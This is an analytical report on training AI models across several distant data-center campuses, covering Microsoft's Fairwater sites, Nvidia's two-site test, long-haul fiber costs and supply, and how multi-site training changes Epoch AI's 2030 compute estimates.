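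In November 2025, Microsoft announced that its new Fairwater site in Atlanta would work with the one in Wisconsin as an "AI superfactory". The sites are roughly 700 miles (about 1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* (2025). Microsoft said they are so far apart because of where land and power were available. It said the network would let the sites train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters and finish jobs in weeks instead of months.

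Microsoft's statements differ on whether training across campuses had already begun. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure's infrastructure, described in the present tense "a network of sites supporting that one job". In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Guthrie wrote only that the company "can" connect its supercomputers across sites. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that "the goal" was to combine the sites' computing power for a large training job, and that Microsoft would also use the sites to generate data and run finished models.

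Microsoft could not have trained a model across both Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, in 2025. It started up the equipment in its first Wisconsin building in April 2026 and announced on June 23 that the building was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). When Microsoft presented the superfactory in November 2025, the Atlanta site therefore had no other working Fairwater cluster to train with. It could have trained with older Microsoft supercomputers on the same network, but Microsoft did not report such a run.

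By the summer of 2026, the Wisconsin and Georgia sites were both running. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* that the Wisconsin site was operating and connected to the one in Georgia. It named no model that Microsoft or OpenAI had trained on both. The evidence supports a working connection that Microsoft intends for large training runs, but whether it has been used for one is unknown.

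### What a run on both Fairwater sites would look like

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 769,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the Wisconsin site at 369 MW and the equivalent of 446,000 H100s as of July 2026. Together, the two sites have about 1,005 MW of IT power, or 1.2 GW with overhead.

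Combining the two sites gives Microsoft more power than either has alone, but not yet more than the largest single campus, Amazon's New Carlisle, which has about the same amount. At 30% utilization for 100 days, Atlanta alone could perform about 3.9e27 FLOP, and the two sites together about 6.2e27. The larger run would use 12 times as much compute as Grok 4's and about an eighth as much as Epoch's 10 GW run.

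Epoch's 10 GW scenario can be scaled down to check whether the network could carry such a run. If the model and dataset shrink by the same factor, the model has about 25 trillion parameters and trains on 700 trillion tokens. The square-root law gives a critical batch of about 650 million tokens, so the sites would update the model every 8 seconds. With two sites, each has to send the equivalent of one full gradient per update, about 400 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, which a 400 Tbps link would carry in one second.

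If communication and computing didn't overlap at all, the exchange would lengthen the run by about 13%. A round trip through 1,100 km of fiber adds about 11 milliseconds, which is negligible. If only 100 of the network's 400 Tbps linked Wisconsin and Atlanta, the exchange would take four seconds and lengthen the run by half.

Microsoft also reported deploying about 120,000 miles of fiber for the AI network in one year, some newly built and some acquired years earlier. This gives a rough check on bandwidth. If the figure counts every strand separately and all the strands ran straight between the two sites, there would be about 170 strands, or 85 pairs. At the 51.2 Tbps per pair that Epoch assumed for its own network, they could carry about 4.4 Pbps. Microsoft spread the fiber across the country, so this route's share is probably much smaller, although older fiber could add to it. If the figure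 counts miles of cable with many strands each, the capacity could be far higher.

Whatever its exact speed, the link between sites is much slower for each chip than the network inside a site. In Atlanta, Microsoft connects each chip to the others at 800 Gbps. Epoch's estimate of the site's computing capacity implies roughly 300,000 chips. If they all shared a 400 Tbps link, each would have about 1.3 Gbps, or 1/600 of its speed inside the site. Microsoft therefore uses the AI WAN only for traffic that has to leave the site. In the past, all traffic used the same network, whatever the workload required.

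### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia is the only one of these companies to publish a direct comparison between training at one site and training across two sites far apart. In a test that Epoch AI dates to May 2025, Nvidia used its NeMo and Megatron-Core training software to train Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first used 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then 1,536 chips there and 1,536 in another Oracle data center about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia.

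The software combines the gradients in three steps:

1. The chips within each site add up their gradients, and each chip ends up with a different slice of the site's total.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with its counterpart at the other site, so that both have the combined total for that slice.
3. The chips within each site share their slices until all of them have the complete gradient.

Only the second step uses the long link, which carries each site's totals instead of a separate gradient from every group of chips. Nvidia also divided the exchange into small pieces so that the chips could keep computing while earlier pieces were in transit. Each site kept a full set of the optimizer's data (the extra numbers the training software uses to turn gradients into updates), so the sites could update their copies of the model without further traffic between them.

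Training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, with utilization falling from 51% to 49%. Both runs used the same number of chips, so the difference is a fairly clean measure of how much distance slows training. Unlike with DiLoCo, there is no reason to expect a worse model, because the sites synchronized their gradients in the ordinary way.

Nvidia did not give the bandwidth of the link, the type of chip or the length of the run. The number of chips is also slightly uncertain, because Nvidia lists 375 servers with eight chips each, which makes 3,000.

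The missing bandwidth figure matters most, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate of how much bandwidth the test needed. If the chips were H100s, which perform about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and each batch had 4 million tokens, the chips would finish a batch in about 5.4 seconds at 49% utilization. A 16-bit gradient for 340 billion parameters is about 5.4 terabits, so a 1 Tbps link would be enough if communication overlapped with all of the computing. Larger batches would require less bandwidth.

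Nvidia's test probably put little strain on the network by the standards of the largest planned runs. The model in Epoch's 10 GW scenario has 212 times as many parameters and takes about as long per step, so its links would have to carry about 212 times as much data in the same time. The test shows that good software can hide most of the delay from exchanging data when the link is fast enough for the model, but not that anyone can operate a link of several petabits per second over the same distance.

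In the same test, Nvidia measured a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds over 1,000 km, about twice the 10 milliseconds light should take through fiber. The cable probably didn't follow a straight line, and equipment along the way adds a little. If Epoch's estimate for its 4,800 km ring is too low by the same factor, signals would need about 50 milliseconds to go around it instead of 24. Synchronization would then take slightly over 240 milliseconds, just within Epoch's target of 250. The extra delay is therefore not a serious problem for that scenario, though it would be for runs with much shorter steps.

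### The largest run at each distance

The table lists the cases from shortest distance to longest. The scale and bandwidth of most completed runs are missing because the companies have not published them.

| Case | Distance | Scale | Link bandwidth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Undisclosed, several data centers | Superpods of 4,096 chips, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Completed |
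| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed, several clusters | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Completed |
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings, as Epoch AI suspects | 20 to 200 MW, estimated | Undisclosed | Completed |
| Google's Virgo | One campus | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Network introduced in 2026 |
| WhiteFiber Continuum | 83 km | Undisclosed | 136 Tbps | Vendor claim about a link |
| Fairwater 2 and 4, Atlanta | Nearby sites | 636 MW of IT power at Fairwater 2 | 1 Pbps | Planned in November 2025 |
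| Nvidia's test | About 1,000 km | About 3,000 chips | Undisclosed | Completed, 96% of single-site speed |
| Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 1,100 km | 1,005 MW of IT power in total | Up to 400 Tbps, possibly for the whole network | Connected, no run named |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | Four US regions | 12 billion parameters | 2 to 5 Gbps | Completed |
| INTELLECT-1 | Open internet | 10 billion parameters, 6e22 FLOP | Ordinary internet connections | Completed |

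The largest confirmed run at the first distance, between buildings on a campus, is probably GPT-4.5 or Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Google trained these models in more than one place, so each run covered at least this distance, but neither company has published enough to show which run was larger. Epoch's upper estimate for Gemini 2.5 is 200 MW.

No company has both confirmed a training run across campuses in one region and given the distance between them. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra might have been trained across such campuses, and SemiAnalysis claims that Google trains this way. It would be surprising if nobody had done it, since a delay of half a millisecond is small and both Google and Microsoft have campuses close together. The lack of evidence is more likely due to secrecy than to difficulty.

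Nvidia's test is the largest confirmed run between regions, by both parameter count and reported number of chips. At the speed calculated above, its chips would perform about 1.3e25 FLOP in 100 days, or 1/4,000 of Epoch's 10 GW run. Google's 12-billion-parameter model spanned more regions and needed far less bandwidth between them, but was much smaller. The largest completed runs over the open internet have used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP.

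Nvidia used two sites, compared with 23 in the 10 GW scenario, and about 1/1,200 as many chips. If the chips were H100s, they would have needed about 5 MW, or 1/2,000 of the scenario's power.

The gap is much smaller when measured by installed equipment. The two Fairwater sites already have about an eighth of the scenario's 10 GW. If Wisconsin grows to 2,263 MW of IT power by mid-2028, as Epoch AI projects, the two sites together would have about 3.5 GW including overhead, or more than a third of the total. Each link in the scenario needs 6 Pbps. Microsoft's planned link in Atlanta would provide a sixth of that, and the 400 Tbps it announced for the AI WAN is a fifteenth.

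A run on both Fairwater sites today would use nearly half a million chips, about 150 times as many as Nvidia's test. Nvidia says its platform could eventually connect more than 500,000 chips across several data centers, but it has published no results close to that size. Its 96% figure is weak evidence about the failures and slow chips that such a large run would face, whether on one campus or two. A distant second site adds the exchange of data over the long link, and how much this slows training depends mainly on how much bandwidth Microsoft has between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

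## What the links cost, and whether developers would choose several campuses

Extra bandwidth between distant campuses is cheap, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. The 6 Pbps network for the 10 GW run would cost about $410 million and could synchronize all 23 sites in under a quarter of a second. The estimate leaves out some of the most expensive equipment, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the sites. Developers are more likely to hesitate over delivery times, permits and the difficulty of running one job across so many sites.

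### How a long-haul link reaches petabits

One optical fiber can carry many signals at once if each uses a different wavelength of light. At the sending end, an optical module turns data from a switch into light of one wavelength. A multiplexer combines the light from dozens of modules onto a single fiber, and a matching device at the far end separates it again. Traffic in the other direction uses a second fiber, so engineers count fibers in pairs.

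These modules also fit more data onto each wavelength than the ordinary ones inside a data center. Patel and colleagues explain that an ordinary module switches its light among four levels of brightness, which encodes two bits at a time. A long-distance, or "coherent", module also varies the light's phase and uses two polarizations, and typically encodes eight bits at a time. Modules that send 800 Gbps on one wavelength are now standard products.

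Epoch AI assumed 64 such channels on each fiber pair:

capacity per pair = 64 × 800 Gbps = 51.2 Tbps

pairs needed = 6,000 Tbps / 51.2 Tbps = about 118

Epoch rounds this to 120. The assumption matches current practice. *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks*, a presentation by Xenos (2026) for the equipment maker Ciena, describes a real AI network that also has 64 channels per pair, with hundreds of pairs. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put typical capacity at 20 to 60 Tbps per pair, at which the same link would need 100 to 300 pairs.

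The link's 120 fiber pairs would fit easily in one cable. New long-haul routes often have several cables with 864 or 1,728 strands each, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025). An 864-strand cable holds 432 pairs, more than three times what the link needs.

Equipment along the route takes up more space. Light fades as it travels, so operators install amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, usually in small unstaffed buildings. Neighboring sites on Epoch's ring are 209 km apart on average, so each link would need two or three amplifier locations, and the whole ring would need roughly 46 to 69. Xenos says that one building currently holds equipment for 16 fiber pairs. At that density, each location would need eight buildings.

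Ciena now sells amplifiers that fit 128 fiber pairs into one rack, just enough for a 6 Pbps link. Cisco and Nokia have launched similar systems, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*. Without the new design, one of Ciena's customers would have needed 22 buildings for a 20 Pbps network.

### Epoch's cost estimate

| Item | Price | Quantity | Total |
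|---|---|---|---|
| Digging and installation | $53,000 per km | 4,800 km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing for 120 pairs | $6,700 per km | 4,800 km | $32 million |
| Switches | About $21,600 each | About 240 at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| **Whole network** | | | **$410 million** |
| Data-center buildings | About $12 million per MW of IT power | About 7.4 GW | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $3 million each | 51,000 | $150 billion |

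The network would add less than 0.5% to the cost of the buildings, or less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and racks together.

Epoch took the price of digging from a 2023 industry survey, which found a median of $16.25 a foot. A more recent survey, covered in Converge Digest's *Fiber Broadband Association*, found a median of $18.00, which would add less than $30 million to the cost.

### What the estimate leaves out

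Epoch's price list omits optical modules. Every channel needs one at each end, and a 6 Pbps link has 7,500 channels, so the 23 links would need 345,000 modules.

Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) predicted that just over 200,000 modules of this kind would bring in more than $1 billion in 2026, which implies a price of roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the ring's modules would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch's figure for the entire network.

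The modules in that forecast plug directly into a switch. For long-haul networks, Patel and colleagues expected developers to need transponders, separate units that do the same job with more power and are "much more expensive", though they didn't give a price. Whether Epoch's ring would need transponders depends on how far plug-in modules can reach. Cisco lists a reach of over 1,000 km for its 800 Gbps long-reach module with amplifiers along the way, but Juniper Networks gives a nominal 450 km.

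Most, but not all, of the ring's links would be within either limit. By Epoch's coordinates, the five plants in Georgia and South Carolina are at least 500 km from any of the others, so a ring that includes them has at least two links that long. If the modules couldn't reach that far, the developer could receive and resend the signal halfway along each link. The two links would then need another 30,000 modules, which would cost about $150 million.

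The estimate also seems to include too few switches. Each site has about 240, with a combined capacity of 12 Pbps, and its two 6 Pbps links would use all of it. That would leave no ports for connecting to the site's own servers, which have to add up the gradients. Doubling the number of switches would add another $120 million.

Epoch left amplifiers out of its estimate because it expected them to add only $500 to $1,000 per km, or $2.4 million to $4.8 million in total. This looks far too low, since it allows only $50,000 to $100,000 for each of 46 locations, including a building, a power supply, backup power and amplifiers for 118 fiber pairs. But even if the true cost were 100 times higher, amplifiers would add only $240 million to $480 million.

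With these corrections, the network would cost around $2.6 billion, more than six times Epoch's estimate. That is nearly 3% of the cost of the buildings, where Epoch claimed less than 1%. It is still only about 1% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks.

### How large would the error have to be?

Epoch accepted a synchronization delay of up to 5%. At that limit, the work lost from $240 billion of buildings and racks would be worth about $12 billion. The network's price would matter as much as the delay only if it were about 30 times Epoch's estimate of $410 million.

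The table shows how much of that gap expensive optics could explain, with everything else as Epoch priced it.

| Price per channel end | Cost of optics | Network as a share of buildings and racks |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.7 billion | 0.9% |
| $20,000 | $6.9 billion | 3% |
| $34,000 | $11.7 billion | 5% |
| $50,000 | $17 billion | 7% |

Transponders would have to cost about seven times as much as plug-in modules, on every link, to bring the network's share of the cost to 5%. This is becoming less likely. In 2026, Cignal AI found that plug-in modules performed about as well as built-in long-distance optics at 400 Gbps and were closing the gap at 800 Gbps, at a lower cost per bit.

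Actual spending on fiber has been much higher than Epoch's estimate, though it covers much more than one ring. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals presumably serve Microsoft's ordinary cloud traffic too. Even if a developer spent that much on one training network, it would add only about 4% to the cost of a 10 GW project.

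Supply is a more serious problem than price. The ring would need more 800 Gbps modules than Cignal AI expected the world to buy in 2026. They would cost $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the $1.8 billion that network operators spent on coherent modules bought directly from suppliers in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026).

Manufacturers are already struggling to keep up with demand. Ciena was "essentially sold out" going into 2026, with about $5 billion of unfilled orders, according to Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro*, a blog post on market data for the third quarter of 2026, reports that major suppliers were quoting delivery dates into 2028. The writer used ChatGPT extensively, so some details may be wrong, but the post also quotes Jimmy Yu, an analyst at the market research firm Dell'Oro, as saying that demand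 was far ahead of supply.

### Building the fiber

The largest recent fiber project with a known AI customer belongs to Zayo, which owns and leases fiber networks. In April 2026, Zayo announced 8,000 miles of construction for an unnamed "AI infrastructure partner", and in August it named Nvidia as its partner in a project of the same size. About 3,000 miles are new routes, and more than 5,000 are extra cable along its existing routes. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reported that Nvidia is a customer and not an investor. Nvidia will have access to a significant part of the capacity, and Zayo will sell the rest to others.

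The new routes alone are about as long as Epoch's 4,800 km ring, and several of Zayo's corridors cross the same part of the country, including Atlanta to northern Virginia, Columbus to Indianapolis, and Chicago to St. Louis and Memphis. Zayo plans 15 million miles of individual fibers for the project, or an average of about 1,900 fibers along each route. With 64 channels of 800 Gbps on every pair of fibers, an average route could carry about 48 Pbps, eight times what one link in Epoch's ring needs.

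Lumen, Zayo's closest rival in size, is also building. It plans to add 34 million miles of intercity fiber by the end of 2028, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025). Some of the fiber will go into empty conduit left over from the dot-com boom, which saves digging new trenches. Contractors are also building long-haul links to OpenAI's campus in Abilene, with amplifier buildings about every 50 miles, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026).

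These projects show that companies expect much more traffic between data centers, but not that they will use the fiber for training. The same cables can carry synthetic data, copies of finished models and requests from users.

A new fiber route takes from one to several years to build. Network Connex, a contractor that worked for Zayo, describes a 700-mile route with 16 amplifier sites and a 12-month construction window, which it calls compressed. A 500-mile route from St. Louis to Tulsa, with a large cloud company as its main tenant, should be finished in the third quarter of 2027, according to JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route*. A 392-mile route between Columbus and Chicago will take until the end of 2028, according to Converge Digest's *Lightpath to Build 392-Mile Columbus–Chicago Fiber Corridor*. It crosses three states and needs new underground conduit for 327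 miles.

Planning and permits add to the construction time. Troy Lupe, who runs Zayo's network, said long-haul construction takes "years of planning, permitting, materials, and disciplined execution". He was announcing an agreement to secure fiber from the manufacturer Corning through the end of the decade, so cable may also be in short supply.

A developer that orders fiber for a new campus when it applies for power would probably still get the fiber first, because a large grid connection takes over 55 months. But a developer that decides to link campuses only after they are running could wait years for fiber, unless the route already has some to spare.

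### Why developers might want several campuses

The strongest reason to use several campuses is still access to power. Epoch AI argues that the wait for a grid connection is longer for larger loads, which favors smaller sites. But all 23 sites in its example exceed the 200 MW threshold for the 55-month wait. To stay below it, a developer would have to divide 10 GW among more than 50 sites. With 23 sites, it could at least apply to several utilities at once, and one refusal wouldn't stop the whole project.

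Utilities also worry about being left with expensive equipment and no customer. A 10 GW campus could require new power plants and transmission lines that nobody else nearby needs. If demand for AI falls or the developer goes bankrupt, the utility has to find another buyer for that power, which is much harder than reselling 400 MW. Epoch thinks this risk is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies to build data centers for them.

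Transmission lines are another limit. The highest-capacity lines in the United States, with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A 10 GW campus supplied from far away would need at least two such lines. A campus like Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.7 GW when complete, would use less than half the capacity of one line.

A very large campus could also make the grid less stable. Training clusters can change their power use by hundreds of megawatts, and 10 GW is more than some states consume. Spreading the load across several campuses makes the swings smaller at each one. But in a synchronized run, all the sites compute and wait at the same times, and Epoch's sites are all in the eastern half of the country, so the grid there would still have to absorb some of the combined swing.

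Several campuses are also easier to expand in stages. A single campus can't grow once it has used all its land and power, but a network can add another site, so the developer doesn't have to decide the network's final size in advance. The developer can also use the first sites while building the others, although a large campus built in phases has the same advantage.

### Why they might prefer one

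A network between sites adds parts that can fail. Meta, which is redesigning its amplifier buildings, notes that one failed amplifier site takes down the entire route between two cities. If each of the 46 amplifier sites in Epoch's ring failed once a year, the ring would lose a link about every eight days. According to RCR Wireless, any single network failure can send a large training job back to its last saved copy, as a broken chip can.

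The ring could keep working after one link broke if the software were designed to handle it. The sites would then form a line. They could pass their gradients toward the middle, adding them up along the way, and send the total back out, with each link carrying about as much traffic as before. A second break would cut the network in two. A developer could install a backup for every link, which would double the corrected cost estimate to roughly $5 billion, still only about 2% of the project's cost. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which let a site drop out and rejoin, would also help.

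Several campuses also mean more work for engineers, who have to save copies of the model in many places, schedule work across sites of different sizes and keep them synchronized. The developer needs permits, skilled workers and materials at every site, plus permits for the fiber routes between them. Epoch's 23 sites are in nine states. Each smaller power contract also brings its own local approvals, which partly cancels the advantage of dealing with several utilities.

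Flexibility is the best long-term argument for one campus. A single campus can run any training method designed for several, but the reverse isn't always true, because the links between campuses are much slower per chip. If researchers find a better training method that needs constant communication, a developer with one large campus can use it immediately. The recent shift toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data favors several campuses, but Epoch warns that a new advance could reverse that shift.

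Companies' enthusiasm for giant data centers is weak evidence that training across several sites is substantially less efficient, although Transformer suggests that it shows this. Nvidia's two-site test lost less than 4% of its speed, and the other advantages of a single campus could explain the preference without any large loss in efficiency.

### Large sites first, or several campuses already?

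In a 2025 article, Epoch AI expected companies to secure as much power as they could at single sites and to link distant ones only when they had no other option. It thought they would build single sites of up to about 1 GW, and that for clusters above 10 GW they would prefer to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Those predictions don't cover clusters between 1 and 10 GW, but Epoch also expected data centers to reach several gigawatts before developers adopted multi-site training, which suggests that developers would use single campuses for most of that range.

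Patel and colleagues expected the change much sooner. In September 2024, they wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to expand training from one campus to several. They also described a plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to connect very large campuses and run giant training jobs across the country.

Events up to late 2026 favor Epoch's view of the order in which this would happen. Companies have built single sites of around 1 GW and are expanding some to more than 2 GW, but none has named a frontier model that it trained across distant regions. Companies could have trained one in secret, but the equipment market also suggests that most are at an early stage. In June, Yu of Dell'Oro Group (2026) called connecting the AI networks of separate data centers into larger training facilities "the next big thing".

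The companies that do link their sites also seem to be starting with short distances. Ciena's *Developing the first tailored optical solutions for scale across AI applications* says that customers asked the company to avoid amplifier sites along the links "at all costs". Links without amplifier sites can connect campuses in one region, but not campuses as far apart as Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Patel and colleagues were more accurate about the network. Microsoft connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites when they had a combined power capacity of only about 1.2 GW, and Nvidia has reserved capacity on thousands of miles of new fiber. Companies are preparing for multi-site training well below 10 GW, even if they still prefer to train on one campus. Since a new fiber route can take years to build, a developer that expects to need several campuses in 2029 or 2030 has good reason to order the fiber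 now.

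## How far the assumption moves the 2030 ceiling

In Epoch AI's central estimates from 2024, a training run spread over several campuses could use about 8 GW in 2030, while the best single campus would have 5 GW. The run across several campuses could therefore be 1.6 times as large in the same number of days. It could be nine times as large if a developer could pool 45 GW. There would be no gain if the developer could give only half of its power to the run, because the pool would then be no larger than the single campus.

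Except where credited to Epoch or others, the figures below come from putting published inputs into the formula that converts power to FLOP. This method is rougher than Epoch's simulation but easier to check.

### The headline figure already includes several campuses

Epoch AI chose a low, a middle and a high value for each uncertain input in its 2024 model and fitted a probability curve to those three values. The model draws values from these curves and applies the rule given earlier, keeping the one-campus run unless pooled power and the links between sites would both allow a larger one.

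Suppose that in one draw a developer can pool 8 GW, the links would support 1e30 FLOP, and the largest campus has 3 GW. In 150 days, 8 GW yields 2e29 FLOP. That is less than the links allow but more than the 7e28 the campus would yield alone, so the ceiling is 2e29. In another draw, the campus still has 3 GW but the pool has only 2 GW, enough for 5e28. The developer would then use the campus alone, and the ceiling would be 7e28.

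The second outcome is fairly rare. If the two published power ranges are independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the campus has more power than the pool in about one draw in seven. That share is probably lower in Epoch's model, which assumes that the largest campus tends to be bigger when national data-center capacity grows faster (a correlation of 0.5), so a small pool usually comes with a small campus.

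In most draws, the power ceiling depends on training across several campuses, so adding a bonus for multi-site training to the 2e29 FLOP figure counts the same power twice.

### Can one campus reach 2e29 FLOP?

With the chips Epoch expected by 2030 and 40% utilization, 1 GW of power supports about 1.6e26 FLOP a day. A run of 2e29 FLOP therefore takes about 1,230 gigawatt-days, so a developer can use less power by training for longer.

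| Power | What has this much power | Days needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | One campus, low end of Epoch's range | 1,230 |
| 2.7 GW | Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, when complete | 455 |
| 5 GW | One campus, high end | 246 |
| 8 GW | Several campuses, central estimate | 154 |
| 45 GW | Several campuses, high end | 27 |

Epoch's own figures for 5 GW are less favorable and imply a training run of 286 to somewhat over 300 days. A single 5 GW campus would therefore need eight to ten months, but Epoch's simulation capped runs at nine months.

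A run of that length is possible but unusual. According to EPRI, the longest disclosed run among recent large models took 180 days. EPRI also cited an estimate that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because beyond that a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. EPRI considered 200 days plausible for 2030, and in that time a 5 GW campus would perform 1.6e29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cited recent reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. A two-month run at 5 GW would reach 4.9e28 FLOP, a quarter of the headline figure.

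The campus also has to be built in time. At the pace set by projects under construction, the largest campus would have 5 GW, including cooling and other overhead, around August 2029. A developer could then complete a run of 2e29 FLOP at one site before the end of 2030. But the August 2029 date assumes that growth continues for more than a year after the last of the largest projects in Epoch's tracker is complete.

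The sites now being built are much further from the target. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Fairwater in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2e25 FLOP per run, that comes to about 2.3e28 FLOP in five months. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit would roughly double the total, which would still be less than a quarter of 2e29 FLOP.

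Without multi-site training, a developer could reach the headline figure only by using a campus at the top of Epoch's range for most of a year. The midpoint of the one-campus range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 5e28 FLOP. At that midpoint, dropping the assumption lowers the ceiling to about a quarter of the headline figure, because Epoch's middle estimate for a campus is well below 5 GW.

### How much of the gain chips would allow

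A developer with 45 GW of power would still need enough chips to use it. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 100 million H100 equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. This estimate already accounts for competitors' chips and for chips used to serve users.

The multi-site range ends at 2e30 FLOP, nearly seven times the 3e29 FLOP at the top of the one-campus range. The chip limit caps the multi-site run at 9e29 FLOP, only three times the one-campus figure, so it appears to remove more than half of the gain at the top of the range.

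But this compares runs of different lengths. At 40% utilization, 100 million H100s would perform 9e29 FLOP in 130 days, whereas a 45 GW run would take nine months to perform 2e30 FLOP. Comparing power avoids the problem. With chips four times as efficient as the H100, one H100's worth of computing would use about 425 watts, including all overhead.

| Chips available for one run, in H100 equivalents | Power they would draw | Gain from a 45 GW pool over a 5 GW campus |
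|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 8.5 GW | 1.7 times |
| 100 million | 42.5 GW | 8.5 times |
| 400 million | 170 GW | 9 times, since power runs out first |

The median chip supply would therefore remove very little of the ninefold gain. The low supply would remove nearly all of it, but would still provide enough chips for the central pool of 8 GW. Epoch estimated that a 2e29 FLOP run, the headline figure, would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and even the low supply would roughly cover that.

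Recent sales make a severe chip shortage look less likely. In the 2024 model, AI chip production grows 30 to 100% a year and new chips get 44% faster each year, so the annual output of computing power grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly above the middle of that range.

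The age of the chips may matter more than their number. A new 5 GW campus could have the latest chips throughout, while a pool of sites built over several years would have a mix of old and new ones. If half of an 8 GW pool ran on GB200s, the pool would compute only as fast as 5.6 GW of the chips Epoch expected by 2030. It would then be 1.1 times as fast as the new campus, rather than 1.6 times.

### Changing one input at a time

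The starting case below has 30 GW of AI capacity in the United States, of which one company holds 33% and gives 80% of its share to the training run. The largest campus has 5 GW, the run lasts 150 days, and the links between campuses are fast enough not to slow the run. Each later row changes one of these inputs. The last column shows how much larger the run can be with several campuses than with one.

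| Change | Pool | One campus | Several campuses allowed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 8 GW | 1.2e29 | 2.0e29 | 1.6 times |
| Run gets 50% of the company's power | 5 GW | 1.2e29 | 1.2e29 | None |
| Run gets 25% of the company's power | 2.5 GW | 1.2e29 | 1.2e29 | None |
| Largest campus has 2.7 GW | 8 GW | 6.6e28 | 2.0e29 | 3.0 times |
| Largest campus has 10 GW | 8 GW | 2.4e29 | 2.4e29 | None |
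| US AI capacity is 50 GW | 13 GW | 1.2e29 | 3.2e29 | 2.6 times |
| US AI capacity is 80 GW | 21 GW | 1.2e29 | 5.1e29 | 4.2 times |
| Run lasts 60 days | 8 GW | 4.9e28 | 7.8e28 | 1.6 times |
| Run lasts 270 days | 8 GW | 2.2e29 | 3.5e29 | 1.6 times |
| Links carry 400 Tbps | 8 GW | 1.2e29 | 1.2e29 | None |
| Links carry 1, 6 or 20 Pbps | 8 GW | 1.2e29 | 2.0e29 | 1.6 times |

The **share of its power that a developer puts into one run** is the weakest of Epoch's inputs. With 30 GW in the country, a developer has to put in half of its power to match a 5 GW campus. A 25% share would give a pool of 2.5 GW, which is smaller than Fairwater in Wisconsin. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute for inference. The remaining 56% would give a pool of 5.5 GW, but only if OpenAI ran no experiments during the run.

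The company's 33% share also looks high for a specialist AI developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to a May 2026 article listed by Epoch AI. That averages 7 to 10% each. If half of the world's capacity is in the United States and these companies do all their computing there, their average share of American capacity would be 13 to 20%.

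Actual training runs use even less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. On the same assumption about the American share, that is 5% of US capacity, compared with the 26% used in the 8 GW estimate. If that 5% didn't change, 30 GW would provide 1.5 GW for a run.

The largest run's share of computing capacity could rise, though. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted one year. The world's installed capacity has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If both trends continue from 2025 to 2030, the largest run's share will rise from 2.5% to 13% of world capacity, or 26% of US capacity. That matches Epoch's 2024 assumption, but the match is partly luck, because the 90% interval for the 3.2-fold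 trend is 2.3 to 4.3, which gives a share of world capacity anywhere from 2.5% to more than half.

**Size of the largest campus.** A 10 GW campus would have more power than the central pool, so linking it to other sites would add nothing in the table. But its owner would probably have other sites and might connect them. Cost alone wouldn't rule out such a campus. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, building and running gas plants with carbon capture would cost about 40% as much as the chips they powered. The harder problems are pipelines, permits and the wait for a grid connection.

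The 50 GW case for US capacity comes from EPRI's 2025 projections, which range from 30 to 70 GW. No US forecast from 2026 appears to have replaced them, but newer data support a higher starting point. If the US had half of the 30 GW that Epoch estimated worldwide for late 2025, it started from 15 GW. At 40% annual growth, the rate in EPRI's 50 GW projection, US capacity would reach about 80 GW by the end of 2030. This case is optimistic because it requires investment to keep growing as fast as it did in 2025 for five more years.

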